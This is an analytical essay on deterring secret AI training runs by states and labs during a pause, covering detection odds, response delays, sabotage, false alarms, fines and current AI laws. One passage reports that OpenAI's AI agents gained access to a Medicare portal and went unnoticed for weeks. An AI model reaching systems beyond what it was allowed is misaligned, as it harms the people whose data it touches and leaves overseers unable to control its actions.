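Iklé's earlier study for RAND, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), considers four consequences of a detected violation: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because the public soon forgets. He thought sanctions would impress cautious cheaters more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might drop them to protect policies it cared about more. Roberts (2001) reviews Iklé's argument in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*

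Iklé also thought that threatening only to restore the situation before the agreement was weak. A cheater who escapes detection gains an advantage, and one who gets caught is no worse off than if there had never been an agreement. He summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even." To deter cheating, the other side had to show that it would go further, by spending more on defence and accepting a more intense arms race.

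Restarting a paused AI programme only returns both countries to the race they were in before. In Gan's example this still hurts B, which gets 2.5 from the pause and 1.0 from a race. But if the pause were worth only 1.2 to B, deterring it would take a 91 per cent chance of a timely response instead of 32 per cent. Iklé's objection is therefore strongest when the cheater never valued the agreement much. Harsher punishment lowers the required chance in either case. If sanctions took another 1.0 from a caught cheater's payoff, the 32 per cent would fall to 22 per cent.

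To be deterred, B must also believe that A will act on what it finds. If B expects A to act on only half of all timely findings, A needs a 64 per cent chance of a timely finding to deter it. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring that both countries would pay for gives A about a 49 per cent chance, which deters B only if B expects A to act on at least 65 per cent of timely findings. If B expects A to act on fewer than 32 per cent, even perfect detection won't deter it.

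### When restarting is a credible threat

Restarting is dangerous for A too, so B may suspect that A would rather do nothing. Gan's condition for a credible threat is

(1 − p₂) × χ × Z > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁) × Y.

The left side is the strategic value A regains by restarting. Z is the value of strategic control, χ is A's share of it in a race, and 1 − p₂ is the chance that a race doesn't end in catastrophe. The right side is what A loses by restarting. Development costs c and pausing costs d. Restarting also raises the risk of catastrophe, and so of losing Y, the value of survival, from p₁ (one country advancing) to p₂ (two countries advancing).

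In the main example, A recovers 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 by restarting. It loses 0.6 to extra development and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 to the added risk, a total of 0.8. Since 1.2 exceeds 0.8, A restarts, and B should expect it to. With the other values unchanged, the threat stops being credible once a race has more than a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe.

With the 80 per cent risk from Gan's simulation, A would recover only 0.2 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.4 by restarting, less than the 0.6 it would spend on development. A would rather let B break out, so no amount of monitoring can deter B through the threat of a restart. Cooperation can begin only at month 6.1, when safety research during the pause has lowered the risk of a race enough to make the threat credible, and it ends at month 10.4.

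This result is awkward for supporters of a pause. The more dangerous they think a race would be, the more reason they have to want an agreement, but the less believable their threat to respond to cheating by racing.

Fear of catastrophe should restrain B as well, however. With Gan's values and a 2.3 per cent risk under the pause, B would gain nothing from an unanswered breakout if its secret run alone carried more than about a 29 per cent chance of catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, go further, arguing that racing is dangerous even for the winner. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 5 if neither races, a lone racer gets 3 and leaves its rival with 0, and each gets 1 if both race. A country that cheats while its rival complies therefore gets 3 instead of 5, even if nobody finds out. As in the earlier assurance game, detection is useful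 mainly for reassuring each country that the other is complying, though here a one-in-three chance of that is enough to make complying worthwhile.

The dangerous combination is a leader (A) that fears AI and a follower (B) that doesn't, because A would hesitate to restart and B would see little risk in its own run. A could make its threat more believable by passing a law in advance that requires it to restart after a finding, but a mistaken finding would then start a race that neither side wanted. Without such a law, A needs a way to punish B without racing.

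### What a slow response costs

Gan's main example assumes that a restart takes effect immediately. If it takes one month, the last date on which the countries can sustain cooperation moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it takes two, to month 10.9. Each month of delay moves that date about four months earlier because B's catch-up time shrinks by only about a quarter of a month for every month of the pause. Allowing one more month for the response requires B's catch-up time to be a month longer, as it was about four months earlier.

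If the response to a detected violation takes too long, no agreement is possible. At the start of the pause, B needs 12 months to catch up, and the critical window is 6.89 months, so the response can take at most 5.1 months. Halving the cost of monitoring raises this limit to about 8.5 months, and with a two-month response, cooperation then lasts until month 25.4.

### How long governments have taken to respond

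Governments have often taken years to act on evidence of a violation. In the table, the finding is the date when inspectors, a government or the public obtained strong evidence, and the response is the first major penalty or countermeasure.

| Case | Finding | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | August 2002: public exposure | December 2006: first UN sanctions over the programme | 4 years 4 months |
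| Russia's banned missile under the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles | July 2014: public US accusation | August 2019: US withdrawal | 5 years 1 month |
| North Korea's plutonium | 1992: inspectors find discrepancies | October 2006: UN sanctions after its first nuclear test | About 14 years |
| Syria's reactor | Spring 2007: Israel obtains photographs | September 2007: Israeli air strike | About 6 months |

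Every delay in the table is longer than the 5.1 months that Gan's example allows. The UN sanctions on North Korea came after it had tested a bomb.

These dates leave out earlier diplomatic pressure, though. Iran suspended enrichment for part of the time before the UN acted. North Korea froze its plutonium production from 1994 to 2002 under an agreement with the United States, and Roberts reports that the US negotiator, Robert Gallucci, credited sanctions with helping to persuade its leaders. The cases are also unusually difficult, because violations that governments settle within weeks rarely become case studies. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2021) studies disputes over a Soviet radar (1983 to 1993), Iraq (1991 to 2003) and North Korea (1992 to 2009).

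Roberts explains why enforcement is slow when many countries have to agree. A violation may threaten only the cheater's neighbours. Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's breaches, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's. Governments may also dispute the evidence. In the 1980s the United States failed to convince its allies that the Soviet Union and its clients were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. In the 1990s the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and apparently failed to persuade critics that the plant had been making weapons. Roberts adds that some governments find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to help punish a violator.

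If a pause involves only two countries, the one that is cheated can respond alone, which should be much faster. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States began a naval blockade ten days after a spy plane photographed the missiles. But the INF case, which was mainly a dispute between the United States and Russia, still took five years, partly because the United States hoped to bring Russia back into compliance and save the treaty.

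Urgency probably explains much of the difference. A few more Russian missiles hardly changed the military balance, while the missiles in Cuba could soon have been ready to fire. A government that believed a rival was months from breakout would presumably act more like Kennedy's. With AI, though, a government's advisers would probably disagree about whether breakout was close, which would give it less reason to hurry.

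### Responses by speed and force

| Response | Possible speed | Effect on the cheater | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting the paused programme | Up to two months in Gan's examples | Takes away its head start | Brings back the race and its dangers |
| Economic sanctions | Days if allies have prepared; years through the UN | Makes it poorer even if the run succeeds | May not stop a determined government |
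| Cutting off new chips | Immediate if inspectors control deliveries | Slows its later progress | Leaves it the chips it already has |
| Sabotage or attack | About six months in the Syrian case | Delays or destroys the run | Needs a known target and may start a war |

Sanctions can be quick if governments agree on them beforehand. After months of preparation, the United States and its allies imposed heavy sanctions within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but the war continued. A government willing to gamble on an AI breakout is probably more like Iklé's adventurous cheater than his cautious one. A government can fine a company under its own laws but has no such power over a rival state.

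Cutting off a cheater's supply of new chips would do little to slow a secret run, because the run uses chips the cheater already has. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time only from 12 months to 13.3, even when the restriction applies from the first day. A cut-off that began halfway through a run would delay the cheater less. A cut-off would do more harm if the cheater needed many new chips to use its finished system, or expected to spend years on the project.

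Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would have to be very strong, and perhaps respond even to small violations, because a breakout could be worth so much. They find few concrete proposals for such enforcement and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence based on sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, and then to broader hostilities. A government can sabotage a rival's training run without training anything itself, so the threat could be credible even when joining a race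 would be too dangerous.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would usually delay a project without stopping it. Developers watch a training run closely, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved copy of the model. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11 per cent of the chips halfway through a 12-month run, and speed is proportional to the number of chips, the remaining six months of work would take about 6.7 months, a delay of around three weeks. To delay the run by a year, the attack would have to destroy two-thirds of the chips.

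Tabletop games also suggest that sabotage would delay AI projects rather than stop them. In the games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. The sample is small, and players may not act as governments would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars involving countries with strong cyber forces.

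A threat to delay the run may be too weak to deter a cheater that expects to gain lasting dominance. In that case the defender must also threaten strikes on other assets, which MIRI considers more likely to cause escalation than an attack that only stops the project. But a short delay can still help the defender. If the defender needs two months to restart and sabotage gains it two months, it recovers all the time it lost while responding.

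MIRI's other main objection is about when sabotage should begin. Hendrycks has suggested that thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research could be a red line, and thinks such a project would take months and be visible to rivals. MIRI replies that such a project could move too fast for rivals to notice and respond, and that automation will increase gradually, with no obvious moment to act. MAIM is also supposed to give states leverage to demand inspections, but they would need inspections first to know when to carry out their threat of sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

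*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal in reply. The original argument was that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage, so threats of sabotage are likely with or without a plan. It also held that stabilising measures could turn these threats into a workable form of deterrence. This is a good reason to make such threats safer, but it doesn't show that they would work.

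An agreement on training would remove some of these difficulties. It could ban undeclared runs above a set size, well before AI automates its own research, and provide for inspections from the start. MIRI recommends earlier red lines that outsiders can monitor, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Sabotage would then be a last resort for enforcing the agreement. The attackers would still have to find the hidden site, and they might know that a secret run existed without knowing where it was.

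Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence of this kind to be temporary. Better chips and algorithms keep changing what a rival could build and how easily it could hide the work. Projects may also become secure enough to resist hackers and saboteurs, leaving missiles as the only threat. They warn that a state might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a powerful system there, risking nuclear war. Since an AI race also makes war more likely, they can't tell whether deterrence or a race is more dangerous. They suggest that deterrence could gain time for cooperation, unless it creates so much hostility that cooperation becomes impossible.

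### Alarms that may be false

Most alarms can be false even when the monitoring is good. Suppose A thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that B is running a secret project. The monitoring system raises an alarm in 90 per cent of cases where there is such a project and in 10 per cent of cases where there isn't. Out of 1,000 cases like this, B would be cheating in 20, and the system would raise an alarm in 18 of them. It would also raise an alarm in 98 of the 980 innocent cases. Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 16 per cent, would be real.

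Gan's payoffs give an idea of how sure A should be before it restarts. If B is cheating, A gains 0.4 by restarting, because it gets 1.0 instead of 0.6. If B is innocent, A destroys the pause and gets 1.0 instead of 2.5, a loss of 1.5. Restarting is worthwhile only if

0.4 × p > 1.5 × (1 − p),

where p is the chance that B is cheating. A therefore has to be at least 79 per cent sure, and one alarm falls far short of that.

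A second alarm from an independent and equally good source raises the probability that B is cheating to 62 per cent, and a third raises it to 94 per cent. Repeating the same measurement may only repeat the same mistake, so the further alarms should come from a different kind of evidence, such as a site visit after a suspicious satellite image. Requiring three alarms would also miss more cheating, because all three sources raise an alarm only 73 per cent of the time when B is cheating.

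Waiting for further checks leaves A less time to respond. Suppose the first alarm comes three months after B starts its run and each further check takes two months. After two further checks, in month 7, A is 94 per cent sure. If a restart takes two months, it takes effect in month 9. If B starts its run at the beginning of Gan's pause, it needs 12 months to reach breakout, so A has three months to spare. If B starts a year into the pause, it needs 8.6 months, and the restart comes about 12 days late. If B starts two years in, it needs 5.7 months, and the restart comes more than three months late.

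The same dilemma worried nuclear strategists. According to a passage on missile warning reproduced on the blog Isegoria, forces able to react within fifteen minutes may deter well but present "an awful choice" when a warning is uncertain. Missiles in hardened silos or submarines can survive an attack, so their owners can wait. The AI equivalent would be preparing for a rival's breakout, for example by strengthening cyber defences. A country that could withstand a temporary disadvantage would have more time to check whether an alarm was real.

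### Graded responses agreed in advance

A government can respond with measures short of restarting, which require less certainty because it loses less if its suspicion is wrong. Suppose an urgent inspection lowers A's payoff by 0.05 if B is innocent and raises it by 0.3 if B is cheating. The inspection is worthwhile once the chance of cheating exceeds 0.05/0.35, or about 14 per cent, so a single alarm is enough to justify it.

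War on the Rocks describes an agreement in which the parties decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences will be. A joint secretariat could request access to a site when evidence suggests a violation. Given the alarm figures above, the steps might look like this.

| Evidence | Chance of cheating | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 16% | Inspection within days; A prepares to restart |
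| Two independent alarms | 62% | Chip deliveries stop; A may restart temporarily |
| Three independent alarms | 94% | Full restart and sanctions |

Early preparation saves the most time. In the example, A could prepare during the two months after the first alarm and restart as soon as the third arrived, in month 7 instead of month 9. That would be soon enough one year into the pause, but too late after two years.

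To act by then, A would have to respond to two alarms in month 5, when it is only 62 per cent sure that B is cheating. This could be reasonable if the restart were temporary. If the parties had agreed how to stop again once an inspection cleared B, A's loss from a mistaken restart might be 0.4 instead of 1.5, and A would need to be only 50 per cent sure. The rules would have to forbid A from keeping any advantage gained during the restart, or A would have a reason to declare alarms on weak evidence.

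Steps agreed in advance would also reduce the lengthy bargaining after a finding, and B would know beforehand what to expect if it cheated. But B would learn from the first step that A was suspicious, and might respond by moving the project or speeding it up. B could also refuse an inspection. Iraq's obstruction in the 1990s shows that a government can refuse in order to protect other secrets, so the agreement should treat a refusal as further evidence of cheating, not as proof.

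Procedures also don't guarantee that anyone will follow them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a standing commission to handle questions of compliance with their arms agreements. Roberts quotes a US defence secretary who compared it to a carpet under which Soviet violations disappeared. If a joint body can act only by consensus, the accused country can block any action. To meet a deadline of a few months, the agreement would probably have to let the injured country take the next step alone if the accused country had not answered the evidence by a fixed date.

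## Whether the results hold for a state and for a lab

A government can search a company, fine it, cut off its supply of chips and order it to switch off a model. No one has these powers over the United States or China. A secret run by a private lab should therefore be easier to find and punish than one by a state. Current law makes little use of this advantage, because its fines are mostly small compared with what a run could be worth, and many of its deadlines concern accidents rather than secret runs.

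### How the two kinds of cheater differ

| | State | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a secret run | Military and political advantage | Revenue, investment and a lead over competitors |
| Time horizon | Decades for the country, often a few years for its leaders | Often the next product or funding round |
| Access for inspectors | Only what the state agrees to | Whatever courts and regulators can order |
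| Who punishes | Rival states | Its own government, and governments in its markets |
| Largest penalty | Sanctions, a renewed race, sabotage or war | Loss of all its assets, closure, prison for managers |
| Insiders who may talk | Vetted staff whom the state can isolate or threaten | Employees who can resign, suppliers, cloud companies |

A lab makes much of its money by selling access to its models, and customers notice a new one. The final text of New York's RAISE Act also requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it releases the model. A lab that secretly trains a model to sell can therefore hide the training only until release. It could hide the training for longer if it used the model only for its own research, and a state could use a model for intelligence work for years without showing it to anybody.

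Labs are probably less patient than states, because investors want growth and a competitor may release a better model within months. A lab close to bankruptcy has even less reason to worry about later punishment. If it has a 30 per cent chance of failing each year, the longest mean detection delay that still deters it in the repeated game without breakout falls from 20 years to just under three.

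Punishing a lab is also less dangerous than restarting a race with a rival state, because a regulator can fine or close a lab without training any AI itself. The regulator may still hesitate if the lab supplies the armed forces or is the country's best hope of staying ahead of foreign competitors.

### Fines and the chance of paying them

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated an offender as someone who compares the gain from an offence with the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. For a fine F and a chance of conviction p, an offence that brings in G doesn't pay if

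p × F ≥ G.

Suppose a secret run is worth $1 billion a month to a lab. Deterring a one-month run takes a fine of $1 billion if conviction is certain, $2 billion if the chance of conviction is 50 per cent and $10 billion if it is 10 per cent. Becker pointed out that inspectors and courts cost money, while raising a fine costs the state very little. A government could therefore save money by catching fewer offenders and fining each of them more.

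The same comparison gives a deadline for detection. If the run brings in g a month and the lab keeps the money, a certain fine deters only if detection comes within

D = F/g months.

The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover. For a lab with a turnover of $30 billion, that is $900 million. If the lab gains $1 billion a month from a secret run, D is 0.9 months, or 27 days. A lab that expected to stay hidden for two months would make $2 billion and lose less than half of it to the fine.

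The next table applies the formula to other amounts.

| Fine | Amount | Time in which the run earns it |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum per violation | $1 million | 43 minutes |
| New York's maximum for a repeat violation | $3 million | About 2 hours |
| Repeat fine in earlier drafts of New York's law | $30 million | About 22 hours |
| 3 per cent of a $30 billion turnover | $900 million | 27 days |
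| Everything a lab with $20 billion in assets could pay | $20 billion | 20 months |

California's maximum fine comes from the state code, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reports that the New York fines were $10 million and $30 million in earlier versions, before negotiators cut them to a tenth. A lab might commit several violations in one run, but the run would earn enough to pay even ten of California's maximum fines in only about seven hours.

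The 27-day limit assumes that the lab is certain to be caught. Suppose instead that a run would last a year and be worth $12 billion, and that inspectors either find it on the first day or never find it. The lab then loses $0.9 billion with probability p and gains $12 billion otherwise, so p must be at least 12/12.9, or 93 per cent, to deter it. In Gan's game 32 per cent was enough, because a country that got caught lost about twice as much as a successful cheater gained.

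Employees might report a secret run early. If 1,000 people know about the run, each would need about a 1.35 per cent chance of reporting it in any given year to bring the mean delay down to 27 days. California's SB 53 protects employees who report, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) notes that those who sue can win only injunctions and their legal fees. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty when it exceeds $1 million. On a $900 million fine, an informant would receive $90–270 million, which should tempt at least one engineer in a thousand to report. The same share of California's maximum fine would be at most $300,000, probably too little to make up for a lost career.

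### Labs that cannot pay

In Becker's model, a larger fine can make up for a lower chance of punishment, but only up to the amount the offender can pay. Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a party that can't pay for all the harm it might cause takes too little care, because it ignores any loss beyond its own assets.

A lab with $20 billion in assets might consider a secret run that has a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the lab can lose at most $20 billion, so it counts only $200 million of expected loss, a fiftieth of the true figure. Raising its legal liability from $20 billion to $1 trillion would not change this, because the lab cannot pay more than it has.

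The limit on fines also affects how reliable and how fast detection must be. To deter a run worth $12 billion with a fine of at most $20 billion, the chance of conviction has to be at least 60 per cent. A weaker lab with $2 billion left would be deterred only if it were certain of being caught within two months. The labs closest to failure are therefore the hardest to deter with fines, and they may also be the most tempted to risk a secret run.

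Governments could partly solve this problem by requiring a deposit or insurance before a lab may run a large cluster, so that money is available even if the lab fails. They could also partly solve it by punishing managers personally, since a manager's fear of prison doesn't depend on the company's assets. The New York act provides only for civil penalties against developers.

Shavell's argument also supports stopping a dangerous run rather than fining the lab afterwards. If the damage would exceed what the lab can pay, verifiers have to detect the run before it does the damage, however large the fine.

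### Taking away the gains or the model

A court could make the lab give up its earnings from the run as well as pay the fine. Even slow detection would then deter a lab that is certain to be found eventually, because it would lose every extra month of earnings. But if the lab might never be found, the chance of detection in the year-long example still has to be 93 per cent, because the $900 million fine is small next to the $12 billion the lab keeps if it escapes detection. Charging three times the gains would lower the required chance to one in three.

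This works well for revenue but badly for knowledge, because a lab that used a secret system to improve its next model has a head start that courts can't easily measure or take away.

A regulator can remove a lab's future earnings by withdrawing the model from the market. Suppose training takes six months and costs $1 billion, and the finished model then earns $1 billion a month for two years. If the only penalty is a $900 million fine, the lab makes $22.1 billion after costs whether inspectors find the run in the first week or the last, as long as it may finish training and keep selling the model. If the regulator also stops the run and withdraws the model, a lab found in month t, after release, earns only $(t − 6) billion. It breaks even at month 7.9, when those earnings equal the $1.9 billion cost of training and the fine. Withdrawal therefore gives inspectors almost eight months to find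 the run, compared with the 27 days they had when the run earned money from the first day.

But this again requires the lab to be certain that it will get caught. If inspectors either find the run by the release date or never find it, they need about a 92 per cent chance of finding it to deter the lab. With a fine of $20 billion, a 52 per cent chance could be enough.

Orders of this kind have precedents. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo-app company Everalbum delete facial-recognition algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine the developer if it refuses. In the example, a withdrawal from the EU alone wouldn't be enough to deter the lab, because it would still make more than $17 billion if a fifth of its sales came from Europe.

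### What current law requires, and how soon

None of the main rules sets a maximum size for a training run.

| Rule | Who it covers | Timetable | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | Notice within two weeks of crossing the threshold or knowing that a model will cross it | No ceiling; notice and safety duties |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Disclosure only |
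| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Serious incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | Disclosure; large developers must also register |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Large developers | Independent audits every year from 2028 | Disclosure and audit |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies that signed it | No deadlines | None |

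The EU's two-week notice period comes closest to a rule against secret runs. It begins as soon as a developer knows that a model will cross the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and developers of large models have to plan their computing in advance. An honest lab would therefore usually have to give notice before the run was over, and a lab that kept quiet would be breaking the law while it trained. If the period began only when a run crossed the threshold, a lab with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation, which performs 10^25 FLOP in about three days, could do almost six times that much training before notice was due. A lab that never put the model on the EU market might be outside the act altogether, and the act also exempts military and national security uses.

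The American deadlines are triggered by safety incidents, not by training runs. SB 53's 15 days run from the discovery of a "critical safety incident", according to the National Law Review. New York's text defines such an incident mainly by death, injury or other serious harm, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way. A secret run that goes to plan is not an incident, so it triggers neither deadline.

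In both states, large developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, must also send officials a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This could reveal an unreleased model, but a lab that wanted to hide one would leave it out, and neither law provides for inspectors to count chips. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency.

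New York goes further than California by barring a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts but not its training runs, so a lab that has filed one can start a new run without telling anybody. Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day on top of other penalties, while the run in the example earns $33 million a day.

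Enforcement is at least becoming more organised. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, New York has opened its registration portal, and on 17 November 2026 its Attorney General announced a unit for enforcing AI law. The act applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that California's SB 53 has no such express limit and may reach developers outside the state.

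Illinois adds independent audits of compliance with safety rules, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Even if an auditor were certain to notice a secret run, a run that began just after an annual audit would have a year before the next. At the start of a pause, Gan's follower needs a year to reach breakout, so detection at the next audit would leave no time to respond. Yearly audits might still deter a lab if auditors could examine past chip use and the penalty for an old run were large.

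In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies compares the White House accord with the legal standard for those agreements. Such agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord says the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt controls and audits, and it uses "will" only for a promise to hold regular meetings. A lab that broke the accord could lose reputation and political goodwill but would pay no fine.

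### How long disclosure takes in practice

A recent incident shows how much time can pass before a reporting deadline starts to run. In June 2026, OpenAI's AI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it on 10 September. This was a security incident, not a secret training run, and the dates don't suggest that the company planned it.

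Depending on the exact dates, 32 to 91 days passed before OpenAI knew, and another 10 to 40 before it reported. A 72-hour deadline would have cut one to about five weeks from a total delay of 10 to 14 weeks. No reporting deadline would have shortened the rest, which came before the company knew.

If a lab's managers train in secret, they know about the run from the first day, so this part of the delay would normally disappear, but they wouldn't intend to report the run. The incident is a better guide to cases where a small team starts a forbidden run without its managers' knowledge. OpenAI took at least 32 days to learn what its own agents had done, longer than the 27 days in the fine example. One incident can't establish a typical delay, but it suggests that a law should require labs to monitor their own computing as well as report what they happen to find.

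### Racing among labs

How much a lab gains by cheating depends on its competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. They compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe caused by any of them would destroy the value of all three.

In the main example, racing labs spend half their compute on this research. They take 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The labs would jointly do best if a rule set every lab's share at 0.06 per cent. The same progress would then take 69 months, and the risk of catastrophe would fall to 6 per cent.

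In the model, the difference comes from how much safety a lab demands in return for one more month of delay. Under a common rule, labs accept the month if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger, by 0.25 percentage points, while a racing lab requires a cut of 8.3 points. Of the roughly 8 extra points, 0.5 arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 because a month's delay helps its competitors win the prize.

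Two competing labs would each use 11 per cent of their compute for capability research, three would use 50 per cent, and four or more would use everything not reserved for safety. If one of three labs cut its share to 0.06 per cent by itself, the other two would cut theirs only to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the common rule achieves. Gan concludes that a voluntary promise to go slowly would not hold, and that the White House accord would not slow the race because it leaves each lab free to choose its speed.

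These numbers depend on how strongly the prize rewards speed, which nobody measured. The model uses whatever value makes three labs spend half their compute on research, and it leaves out the revenue labs earn along the way. When the danger at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, competition for the prize explains less of the difference in risk.

The model has no inspectors, but its contest formula can show what a secret head start would be worth if the other two labs kept to a common rule. With a head start of h months, a lab wins the prize with probability

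e^(0.075h)/(e^(0.075h) + 2).

In the example, the prize is worth three times what each lab keeps even if it loses. The results below leave out discounting and the extra danger.

| Head start | Chance of winning the prize | Rise in the lab's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0% |
| 1 month | 35% | 2.5% |
| 3 months | 39% | 8% |
| 6 months | 44% | 16% |
| 12 months | 55% | 33% |

A lab in this contest has no single breakout date, and each month of cheating improves its odds a little. Finding and stopping the run after one month instead of twelve removes more than nine-tenths of the benefit, but what remains can still be large. For example, if the lab expected to be worth $300 billion (an invented figure), a one-month head start would add about $7.6 billion, more than eight times the fine in the earlier example.

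Instead of fining a cheating lab, a regulator could halt its research for two months for every month of the secret run. A lab caught after three months would then end up three months behind its competitors. The regulator wouldn't need to estimate the lab's gains, and a lab short of cash couldn't escape the penalty by going bankrupt. But inspectors would have to make sure the lab stopped its research, and a government that feared foreign competitors might be reluctant to impose the penalty.

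### When a lab and a state are both involved

A state may protect a lab that cheats. It could warn the lab of inspections, refuse to hand over records or quietly repay its fines. The lab then faces almost no domestic penalty, and another country has to treat the secret training run as the state's own. The other country can still punish the lab directly by blocking its sales or its supply of chips. For example, the United States restricted exports to the Chinese AI company Zhipu in January 2025. Such measures would do more harm to a lab that needs foreign customers than to one that relies on government contracts.

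In other cases the state may not know about a lab's secret run. Suppose A finds such a run in B, and B's government learns of it from A. B can probably stop the run faster than A could restart a programme, because B's police can enter the building and cut off the power. If A restarted immediately, it would punish a government that had complied, and might not stop the lab.

However, A can't excuse B whenever B says it didn't know about a run, or B would have a reason not to look. One solution would be to give B a fixed period, say two weeks, to open the site and stop the run, and to treat a refusal as cheating by the state. At the start of Gan's pause, a lab with the follower's resources would need 12 months to reach breakout. If A needed two months to restart, it would have to find the run within nine and a half months to leave time for both B's two weeks and its own restart. A year into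 the pause, the limit would be about six months.

Scher and Thiergart imagine a related case in which an American company and the US government develop an AI system able to do almost all remote work. China fears that either of them will use it to build a far more powerful one, and threatens war. The two countries then agree on monitoring that applies mostly to the United States, which in this scenario has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China has too little compute to respond to a secret run by racing, so its threat doesn't depend on how quickly it could restart training. China also cares little whether a company or the government did the training. A treaty for this situation would have to hold the US government responsible for every large cluster on its territory, whoever owned it.

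When there are many labs, finding one secret run tells inspectors little about the others. Suppose five labs each start a secret run and inspectors have an independent 32 per cent chance of finding each in time. They would find all five only about three times in 1,000. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding all five, they would need a 98 per cent chance of finding each one.

Deterrence is less demanding, because each lab considers only its own chance of getting caught. A team that would make 0.2 findings a month at a single lab makes 0.04 at each of five if it divides its time equally. With Gan's payoffs and a 12-month window, that rate is still slightly above the 0.032 needed to deter each lab. But limiting every lab's chance of success to 10 per cent would take almost five times as many inspectors. A regulator that finds one run should probably inspect the other labs immediately, since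 they compete for the same prize and may have made the same calculation.

### Which earlier results carry over

| Earlier result | For a state | For a lab |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting relationship makes slow detection sufficient | Only if breakout doesn't end the relationship | Only if the lab expects to survive and the penalty grows with the gain |
| Detection must come before breakout | Yes, if breakout makes the state immune to punishment | Not always, because a court can act later; yes if the harm is irreversible |
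| About a one-in-three chance of timely detection is enough | With Gan's payoffs | Not with current fines; possible if penalties are about three times the gains |
| A small hidden stock of chips gives inspectors more time | Yes | Yes, and regulators can demand sales and cloud records |
| The time available shrinks during a pause | Yes | Yes, but monitoring doesn't need the lab's consent |
| A hidden site could stay secret for years | Yes | Less likely, because regulators can compel access and insiders can leave |
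| Punishment may come too late or not at all | Yes | Faster in principle, unless the government protects the lab |

The exception for irreversible harm could apply to many labs. A lab can't recall the copies of a finished model it has published for anyone to download, or forget what it learned by using the model to design a better one. Inspectors therefore have to find the run before the lab takes either step, much as they would with a state. A lab might also become so important to its government that no regulator dares to close it, which would protect the lab as breakout protects a state.

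How long a pause can last depends most on whether it needs the consent of those it binds. In Gan's main example, two countries end their pause after month 18.9, when monitoring becomes too expensive for them. A lab can't withdraw from a law, and a government could impose the extra monitoring and charge the lab for the inspections. The law would then last as long as voters and courts supported it.

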